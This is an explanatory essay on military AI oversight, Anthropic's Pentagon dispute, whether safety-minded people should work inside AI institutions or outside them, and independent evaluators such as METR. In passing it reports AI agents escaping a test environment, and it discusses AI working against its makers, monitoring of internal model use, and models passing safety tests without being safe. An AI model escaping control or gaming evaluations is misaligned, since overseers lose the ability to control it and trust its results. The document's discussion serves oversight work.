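Some military systems never need senior review. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, or to AI that recommends targets without being part of a weapon. It also exempts from senior review some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. Defensive systems can still kill the wrong people, as in the Iraq war in 2003, when American Patriot air defence batteries mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

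The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole. The waiver removes the two senior approvals, but the directive's requirements for testing and legal review still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a recent law requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver. The department must also report changes to the directive within 30 days and send Congress a yearly report on autonomous weapons through 2029, so congressional aides can now ask about decisions that officials once made in private.

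Nobody outside the department knows how well the review works. Human Rights Watch reports that, according to a spokesperson, no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019, seven years after the policy began. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or perhaps the services had avoided such designs. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean a commander's decision to send the weapon into a particular area, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

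### Too few testers

Two of the offices that should examine military AI are short of staff. One is the operational testing office, which Hegseth ordered in May 2025 to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year. Staffing later recovered in part, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, warned that the testing office would find it hard to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that some of the remaining staff now handle weapons outside their expertise.

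Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan by April, and its responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

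### What serving personnel may say

Service members who lose an argument about a weapon have few ways to continue it in public. A 2008 directive lets active-duty troops vote, donate to campaigns and write letters to newspapers, but they can't speak at partisan events or campaign for a candidate. Warning that AI could escape human control doesn't by itself break these rules, just as it doesn't break the Hatch Act for civilians. But a commissioned officer who uses contemptuous words about the president or the defence secretary commits a crime under military law.

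Officers who want to publish on military matters usually have to submit the text for security review first. Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets, not opinions, and the review can take weeks. People who have held a security clearance must protect classified information for life. Losing the clearance ends most careers in military AI. Courts have rarely questioned the government's reasons for revoking one since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

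Troops must refuse orders that are clearly unlawful, but an order to use a poorly tested weapon is probably lawful if the weapon itself is legal. Someone who refuses because they fear where AI is heading risks a court-martial.

Service members can take a concern outside their chain of command, to an inspector general or a member of Congress. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 forbids anyone from preventing or punishing such contact, as long as it is lawful. Like the federal law for civilian staff, it covers reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken. Service members therefore have better legal protection for reporting a dangerous AI system than most engineers at AI companies do.

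The protection has limits. Service members can share classified information only with people cleared to receive it, and help may come slowly. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the Pentagon's inspector general took an average of 526 days to close investigations of reprisals against military whistleblowers, though the law called for 180. During that time, a person may miss a promotion that a later ruling cannot restore.

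### After retirement

Retired officers can criticise policy, endorse candidates and work for AI companies. They must still protect secrets, and their writing may need security review. Many who draw a military pension also remain subject to military law. In January 2026 Hegseth tried to reduce the retirement rank of Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy captain, after Kelly appeared in a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. A federal judge blocked the punishment in February on free speech grounds. Most retired officers have never faced anything like this, but the case may make some more careful.

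The best-known test of what retired officers can achieve came in December 1996, when about 60 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries called for the elimination of nuclear weapons. They wanted governments to make immediate cuts and take the remaining weapons off alert in stages. Lee Butler, one of the leading voices, had commanded all American strategic nuclear forces until 1994, which made him hard to dismiss as naive.

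The press covered the statement widely, but the governments with nuclear weapons did not adopt its programme. President Clinton's 1997 guidance kept nuclear deterrence, and the United States still keeps land-based missiles on alert. The American stockpile fell from about 11,000 warheads in 1996 to 3,748 in 2023. However, most of the cuts came under George W. Bush, long after the statement, and little evidence suggests that the statement caused them.

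Butler seems to have had more influence in uniform. By his own account, he recommended taking American bombers off alert in 1991, and the president did so that September. He was then advising the person who could give the order, whereas in 1996 he was asking several governments to abandon a policy that their own advisers still supported. The collapse of Soviet power also made his 1991 advice much easier to accept, so his access explains only part of the difference.

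Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, led Project Maven and then the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In February 2026, in a post quoted by the Associated Press, he called Anthropic's limits on military use reasonable and said that large language models weren't ready for fully autonomous weapons. He noted that people might expect him to side with the Pentagon, since he had dealt with Google's protesters in 2018. His background makes it hard to dismiss his view as hostility to the military, but Hegseth announced his decision to blacklist Anthropic the next day.

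### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude, its AI model, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A Pentagon spokesman said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out. The dispute was therefore largely about who should set the limits, and whether a supplier could put them in a contract.

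After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The designation restricts use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and found one designation unlawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

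But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger, the law firm reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

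On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give the company a legally required chance to respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned that the government could punish other companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

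A supplier has the most leverage when the customer can't replace it. Anthropic had little, because OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon the day Hegseth announced his decision. Trump's June memorandum leaves suppliers with even less. It requires agencies to buy from several AI companies and make sure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on or change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says many people saw the policy as a response to Anthropic.

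The same memorandum lets agencies keep an excluded supplier for up to a year at a time if national security requires it, so a company whose models are clearly better than its rivals' might still have bargaining power. Anthropic's refusal also publicised a question that officials had mostly discussed among themselves, and employees at OpenAI and Google then pressed for the same limits. The refusal therefore had some influence outside the Pentagon, even though Anthropic lost its place there.

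Procurement officials and policy staff may have more control over limits on military AI than suppliers do. A company's terms apply to one product, but a condition in Directive 3000.09 applies to every weapon it covers, whoever makes the software. However, the defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a supplier's agreement. A law is harder to remove. By July 2026, a Senate committee had approved new provisions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

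### The Geneva talks and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

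For two years, governments will need diplomats, military lawyers and engineers who can explain what a phrase such as "human control" would mean for a real weapon. The UN forum where governments have debated autonomous weapons works by consensus, so one delegation can block a text that most others support. An adviser to the American or Russian delegation may therefore affect the outcome more than an adviser to a country that already wants a treaty. But that adviser works under instructions and can't publicly argue for a ban the government opposes.

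Hegseth announced on 30 September that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. Each military service will set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

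The command still needs Congress to authorise it, which gives legislators and their aides a chance to add conditions, such as a testing staff that reports to someone other than the commander. But according to the memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. The memo's description of the command's mission, as quoted by Vincent, is about building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and doesn't mention testing or human control.

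The memo also required the services to define careers in robotics. People below the rank of general can write the first training courses and manuals for those careers, which will set habits that are hard to change later.

### Whether insiders make weapons safer or speed them up

Policy can change how a weapon behaves as much as engineering does, so the people who write and apply it can have a real effect. Just Security describes drones made by the defence company Anduril that can find and track targets themselves, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to decide whether to attack. There are no public reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, although the Pentagon hasn't ruled it out.

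They can also appeal to the military's own interests, since commanders don't want weapons that attack their own side. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". A tester who says a drone fails when the enemy jams its signals may be taken more seriously than one who raises the ethics of autonomous killing.

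But critics of such careers can also use this argument. Oliverio writes that the department uses responsible AI to help accelerate adoption. If a tester makes a drone reliable, the services can buy thousands more. A careful lawyer's approval may reassure legislators who would otherwise ask harder questions.

An insider's effect depends largely on what would happen without them. The Pentagon is speeding up adoption anyway, and it kept doing so after the testing office lost most of its posts. One more tester is therefore unlikely to speed up adoption much, and could find faults that nobody else would have looked for. In an office with seven of ten posts empty, the job might otherwise go unfilled. By contrast, an engineer who gives a weapon an ability that no one else could build does speed up its development.

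Leaders who cut a testing office may also ignore its reports, so a safety post offers more influence if a law protects it or if Congress reads the work it produces.

Soldiers might refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters, but a reliable autonomous weapon would carry it out, so better testing doesn't help with the concern about concentration of power. Requiring several officials who answer to different superiors to authorise any domestic use of such weapons would restore part of that check. Policy staff could put the requirement in the directive, but a later defence secretary could remove it, so it would last longer if Congress made it law.

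## Working inside or pressing from outside

By his own account, Lee Butler helped take American bombers off alert while he was a serving general, and his public campaign after retirement changed much less. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, reached a huge audience only by resigning from Anthropic. Neither case settles whether someone worried about AI should work inside an institution or press it from outside. Hirschman's theory explains how a credible threat to leave can strengthen a complaint, but not when a particular person should leave. The choice is hardest at frontier AI companies, because people who join to make AI safer may also help build dangerous AI sooner.

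### The case for working inside

People who favour working inside usually argue that insiders know more, that managers listen to them more, that they can act immediately, and that someone less careful would replace them if they left.

Insiders know more than outsiders. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) points out that company staff can study stronger models, with more computing power and better collaborators, than most outside researchers can. But insiders often can't share what they learn because they have signed confidentiality agreements. A company worried about leaks may also tell only its senior staff about its most important plans. A junior engineer who joins to watch for danger may therefore see little of it and have no lawful way to publish what they do see.

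Managers also listen to colleagues more than to campaigners, especially colleagues who are good at their jobs. An expert quoted in *Anonymous advice*, an 80,000 Hours survey about jobs that make AI more capable, recommended spending at least 95 percent of working time on the job itself, because criticism from a high performer is far more powerful. But in June 2023, 80,000 Hours warned that employees probably won't influence many specific decisions unless they are very senior. Its updated guide says the hope of influencing a company's decisions or culture shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there.

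Insiders can act quickly because they don't have to wait for a law. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagines a careless company where only ten employees take seriously the risk that AI systems will work against their makers. He thinks those ten could substantially reduce the risk if they were very thoughtful. With little influence over their colleagues, they would have to choose safeguards that take little effort and slow nobody down, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models. Sceptics reply that almost no useful safeguard is that easy to add in a large company, and that managers might stop hiring people who worry about AI if such employees keep causing trouble. Another risk is that the ten would speed up the company's other work.

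The claim about replacements depends on a careful person staying careful. Frontier companies pay very well and often reward people for staying, which 80,000 Hours calls "golden handcuffs". An employee whose shares would lose most of their value if the company stopped training models has a financial reason to believe that stopping is unnecessary. Friends and colleagues may have even more influence. One surveyed expert had noticed that people at these companies often come to believe that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and attributed this largely to motivated reasoning and pressure to conform. After a few years, the careful employee may make the same choices the replacement would have made.

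### The risk of speeding up AI

The strongest argument against joining a frontier company is that most jobs there bring dangerous AI closer. The companies are trying to build extremely powerful systems, and nobody yet knows how to make them safe. Researchers speed up this work directly, and people in sales, fundraising or recruitment speed it up by making the company more successful. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the main effect of most of these jobs. It calls the argument "very powerful" and advises people to avoid such jobs unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders.

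The claim that someone else would do the work anyway is a weak defense of taking a harmful job. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the runner-up would probably have done the work less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies can't find enough good people. The same reasoning makes a safety job look better, because the company gets a better safety researcher than it otherwise would.

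But safety research can also speed up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, gave developers a way to control what models do, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell widely. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of such research still reduces risk on balance, but says experts disagree about which projects have done so.

One expert in the survey used invented numbers to show why lost time matters. In the example, humanity would have five years after inventing artificial general intelligence before somebody used it to destroy the world. A safety problem would take 20 years to solve without such an AI to study, and 10 years with one. Researchers could do half the work in the last five years, but the other half would take ten years beforehand. If companies built the AI in eight years instead of ten, a tenth of the problem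 would still be unsolved when time ran out.

Slowing down has risks too. If chipmakers keep producing more computing power while AI research slows, a later breakthrough could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, leaving people less time to adapt. A careful company that stays ahead might also discourage reckless ones from entering the race. This argument is easy to abuse, since staff at any company can believe theirs is the careful one.

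80,000 Hours separates jobs by how much they speed up AI development. In 2024 it thought that training larger models contributed most and that improving a model after its initial training contributed much less. That distinction is less useful now because developers make models much more capable with reinforcement learning after the initial training. An applicant can learn more from asking what the team's last project allowed the company to do than from the job title.

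### What experts told 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours based its guide partly on three surveys. For the one published in 2023, it asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable. It chose people it considered well informed and knew to have a range of views. Eleven replied, all anonymously. Four leaned towards taking such jobs under some conditions, three advised against it, and four said it depended mainly on the work, though several answers are hard to classify.

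One supporter argued that a worried person who reaches an influential position could do a lot of good while hardly speeding up AI. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more adds only a six-thousandth to the field's work. An opponent wrote that a few top researchers and engineers are responsible for a large share of all progress. If so, an average like this most understates the contribution of the people frontier companies want to hire.

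Another supporter thought a job making AI more capable is worth taking if the employee can honestly reduce, by about 1 percent, one leading company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it. This expert thought a reduction of 0.1 percent might be too small. Hardly anyone could measure such a change, but the threshold shows how much good the expert believed an ordinary employee would need to do to outweigh the harm.

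By August 2024, 80,000 Hours had run two more surveys. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives no figures for them, but reports a lot of disagreement even among people who see the risks in much the same way. So they disagree partly about how companies work and what one employee can change, not just about how dangerous AI is.

Eleven people chosen for their range of views can't show what most experts think. All three surveys also came before AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies, so the same people might answer differently now. 80,000 Hours also has a connection to Anthropic, whose president is married to a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

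### The case for pressing from outside

Outsiders can say things that would get an employee fired. They can criticise a company by name, support a law its managers oppose, or call for it to stop training models altogether. They can also organise voters and customers, whose pressure executives find hard to ignore. Unlike most company staff, they don't make AI more capable.

Outsiders' main weakness is poor information. They may criticize a safeguard that the company has already replaced, or never hear about a test it skipped. Former employees start with better information, but it goes out of date quickly when companies release new models every few months.

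Public pressure can get a subject onto the agenda, but officials and executives usually settle the details with people they already know. Outsiders can earn that access. The advocacy groups behind California's SB 53 took part in the final negotiations after working on the state's AI bills for two years. A researcher who resigns with a widely read public post may get only one meeting with a senator.

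Pressure can also turn people against a cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People identified less with a movement when they saw its activists' actions as harmful or highly disruptive. Most AI campaigners don't protest that way, but one who did could make people less willing to listen to the others.

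### A worked example

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company is deciding whether to stay for three more years or resign publicly now. In this illustration, a researcher who stays influences 4 important decisions a year and raises the chance that each goes well by 1 percentage point. Staying is therefore worth 4 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.12 important decisions changed for the better, the same unit used in the earlier leverage estimates.

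Resigning draws public attention once, which is worth 0.05. From outside, the researcher can then influence one decision a year, again by 0.01, which adds 1 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 over three years. Leaving is therefore worth 0.08, and staying looks better.

That comparison leaves out whoever would take over the job. If a replacement would do half as much good, the researcher adds only 0.06 by staying, and leaving is better. The two choices are equally good if the replacement would do a third as much good. Other assumptions can change the answer too.

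| Assumption | Staying | Leaving now |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would do any of the good in the researcher's place | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| A replacement would do half as much good | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| There is no replacement, but the researcher's work also does 0.02 of harm a year by speeding up AI | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| A replacement would do half as much good, and the researcher resigns publicly after three years | 0.11 | 0.08 |

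In the last case, the researcher gets 0.06 from staying and another 0.05 from resigning at the end. This favors waiting only if resigning would have as much public effect in three years as it would now. Congress may have voted by then, or the public may have lost interest. The researcher may also keep waiting for a better moment, like the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but never resigned over it.

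How the replacement would probably behave matters a great deal, and an insider can learn something about it. They know who else is on the team, who the company has hired recently, and what happened to the work of the last person who left. If the company would leave the post empty or close the team, the first row is the better guide.

### Radical and moderate groups

Some campaigners believe that extreme outsiders help moderate ones, because a demand for outside audits sounds modest next to a demand to shut the companies down. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this idea with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly gave the first group either moderate or radical aims, and either moderate or radical tactics.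 Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

The first experiment was about animal rights. The first group used either moderate tactics, holding peaceful demonstrations, or radical ones, blocking the entrances to meat companies' offices, pouring blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocating violence. The second experiment was about climate change, and its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

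When one group used radical tactics, people became more supportive of the moderate group. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and people identified with it more. People in the climate experiment also said they were more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. Neither experiment found that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

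The radical activists lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 3.94 when it used moderate tactics and 2.99 when it used radical ones, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This is a problem for the campaigners' theory, because the groups usually called radical on AI stand out for their aims, such as a ban on superintelligence, and mostly pursue them through petitions, lobbying and peaceful marches. The experiments give little reason to think that demanding a ban makes a call for audits more popular. They are also a poor argument for violence, which hurts people and can bring repression on a whole movement, as the research review *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* notes.

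Real campaigns may work differently. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that they probably strengthened the contrast by showing people the two groups in quick succession. Opponents could also persuade the public that the two groups are really one, and the radical group might then hurt the moderate one instead of helping it. Two similar experiments by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reported in *The Radical Flank*, had mixed results. In a British experiment with 485 people about university catering, radical activists increased support for the moderates. In an American one with 455 people about fracking, the only effect was that the radicals themselves lost support.

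None of these experiments was about AI or measured whether a decision maker acted differently. An executive who negotiates with an employee or a moderate campaigner knows far more about both sides than someone who has just read two descriptions.

### How insiders and outsiders affect each other

Outsiders can do some of the insiders' work. Shlegeris expects that far more people worried about catastrophic risk will be outside a careless company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to produce research that the few insiders can use directly. For example, an outside group could build and test a monitoring tool so that an employee only has to install it. The group would need to know roughly how the company's systems work, which insiders can often explain without revealing anything confidential.

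Outside pressure can also make an insider's proposal more attractive. A manager who rejected a two-week delay in March may accept it in April if a legislator has started asking about the test. Insiders can also help campaigners by telling them which demands a company could meet quickly, or by publicly confirming what someone who has left said, as several of Coxon's former colleagues did.

People inside one company sometimes influence other companies. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar policies over the following year. Anthropic's voluntary policy later gave California legislators a model for a law requiring large developers to publish such policies.

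But the two groups can also hurt each other. If an outsider publishes a leaked document, managers may share less with all of their safety staff, even those uninvolved in the leak. A leak can also set back cooperation between companies, as the safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI complained. Careless accusations from outside can hurt insiders too, because staff who raise the same concern then look like allies of a hostile campaign.

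Insiders can weaken outside pressure by making a company look safer than it is. A legislator may reason that so many worried researchers wouldn't work there if the danger were serious. Employees can reduce this problem by saying publicly that their job isn't an endorsement, though few do. Companies also hire people who would otherwise have been independent critics, researchers or government advisers. An additional good safety researcher would help a government testing office that has three more than a company that already has a hundred.

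The effect of a resignation also depends on how many worried employees the company has. One departure removes a tenth of them if there are only ten. A company with hundreds loses a much smaller share of its safety work when someone leaves to speak publicly, and more colleagues remain who can confirm what that person says.

### Evaluators with access to a company

Independent evaluators are partly insiders and partly outsiders. They examine a company's models and safety practices, sometimes with access to confidential information, but they work for another organization and can publish at least some of what they find. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has worked with Anthropic on increasingly open terms.

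Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wanted evaluators who know how safety tests can go wrong and hold no shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, with company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026).

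Two reviews that METR published that autumn had different terms.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The risk that Anthropic's models act against people's intentions | The risk from AI that automates research |
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A private version of the report and extensive other confidential data |
| Anthropic's control | It could veto publication or redact any part | It could redact information that wasn't public |
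| What METR could disclose | It said that Anthropic had redacted nothing | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether a finding depended heavily on it |

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but this didn't lead METR to change its conclusions in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. The veto could still matter, because reviewers who know a company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start.

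In November, with more access, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee might have reached the same conclusion but would have found it much harder to publish.

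OpenAI followed with a more limited arrangement, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another safety testing group. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that they would get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

An evaluator can publish a warning but usually can't stop a release. The company can end the arrangement, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending it. Evaluators are in a stronger position if their contract specifies what they may publish, if someone other than the company pays them, and if they can tell readers when a redaction affects their conclusions.

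The state of the science may limit evaluators more than their contracts do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports outside auditing but warns that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. A model can do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. An evaluator who approves a company may therefore reassure the public more than the evidence justifies. For now, an evaluator who publishes the evidence and explains its gaps is probably more useful than one who only announces whether a company has passed.

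### How to plan a move

Anyone who takes a job on the inside can make some decisions before pay, friendships and deadlines start to affect their judgement. The steps below also apply in government or the military, although an officer can't always resign when they want to.

1. Write down in advance what would lead to leaving. A condition such as "if the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague, because its meaning can change with the employee's mood. Better conditions are that the company releases a model after it fails a required safety test, or moves the employee from safety work to making models more capable. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try other roles during hiring. A friend outside the company should keep a copy of the list.

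2. Keep savings and outside contacts. 80,000 Hours suggests having enough money to live on for 6 to 12 months. Shares that the employee can't sell don't count towards this, and neither does a bonus that the company could take back. The employee also needs friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, including some who worry about AI and will say so when the employee seems to be making excuses.

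3. Review the evidence at fixed dates. When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind, Carlini wrote that he would join Anthropic for a year and then decide again what to do. A date makes staying a choice rather than a habit. At each review, the employee can list the decisions they changed since the last one, ask who would have raised the same points without them, and check whether any condition on the list has come true. If they can't name a single changed decision after two reviews, their estimate of what they achieve by staying is probably too high.

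4. Order the moves so that each one keeps the next possible. A person joining a company can ask for written permission to publish on AI policy before signing the contract, when they have the most bargaining power. Someone who later wants to work for a regulator or an evaluator should find out early whether they would have to sell their shares, and whether they could. It usually makes sense to raise a concern internally before leaving, and to leave quietly before criticising the company in public, because the later steps are harder to undo. Carlini gave his general reasons for leaving DeepMind but kept his specific complaints private, which probably made it easier to work with his former colleagues again.

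An employee who has found an urgent danger may have to skip some of these steps. Others may follow the order so carefully that they never reach the public step, because there is always another job that criticism would put at risk. They can guard against this by making a second list, of things they would say publicly even if it hurt their career.
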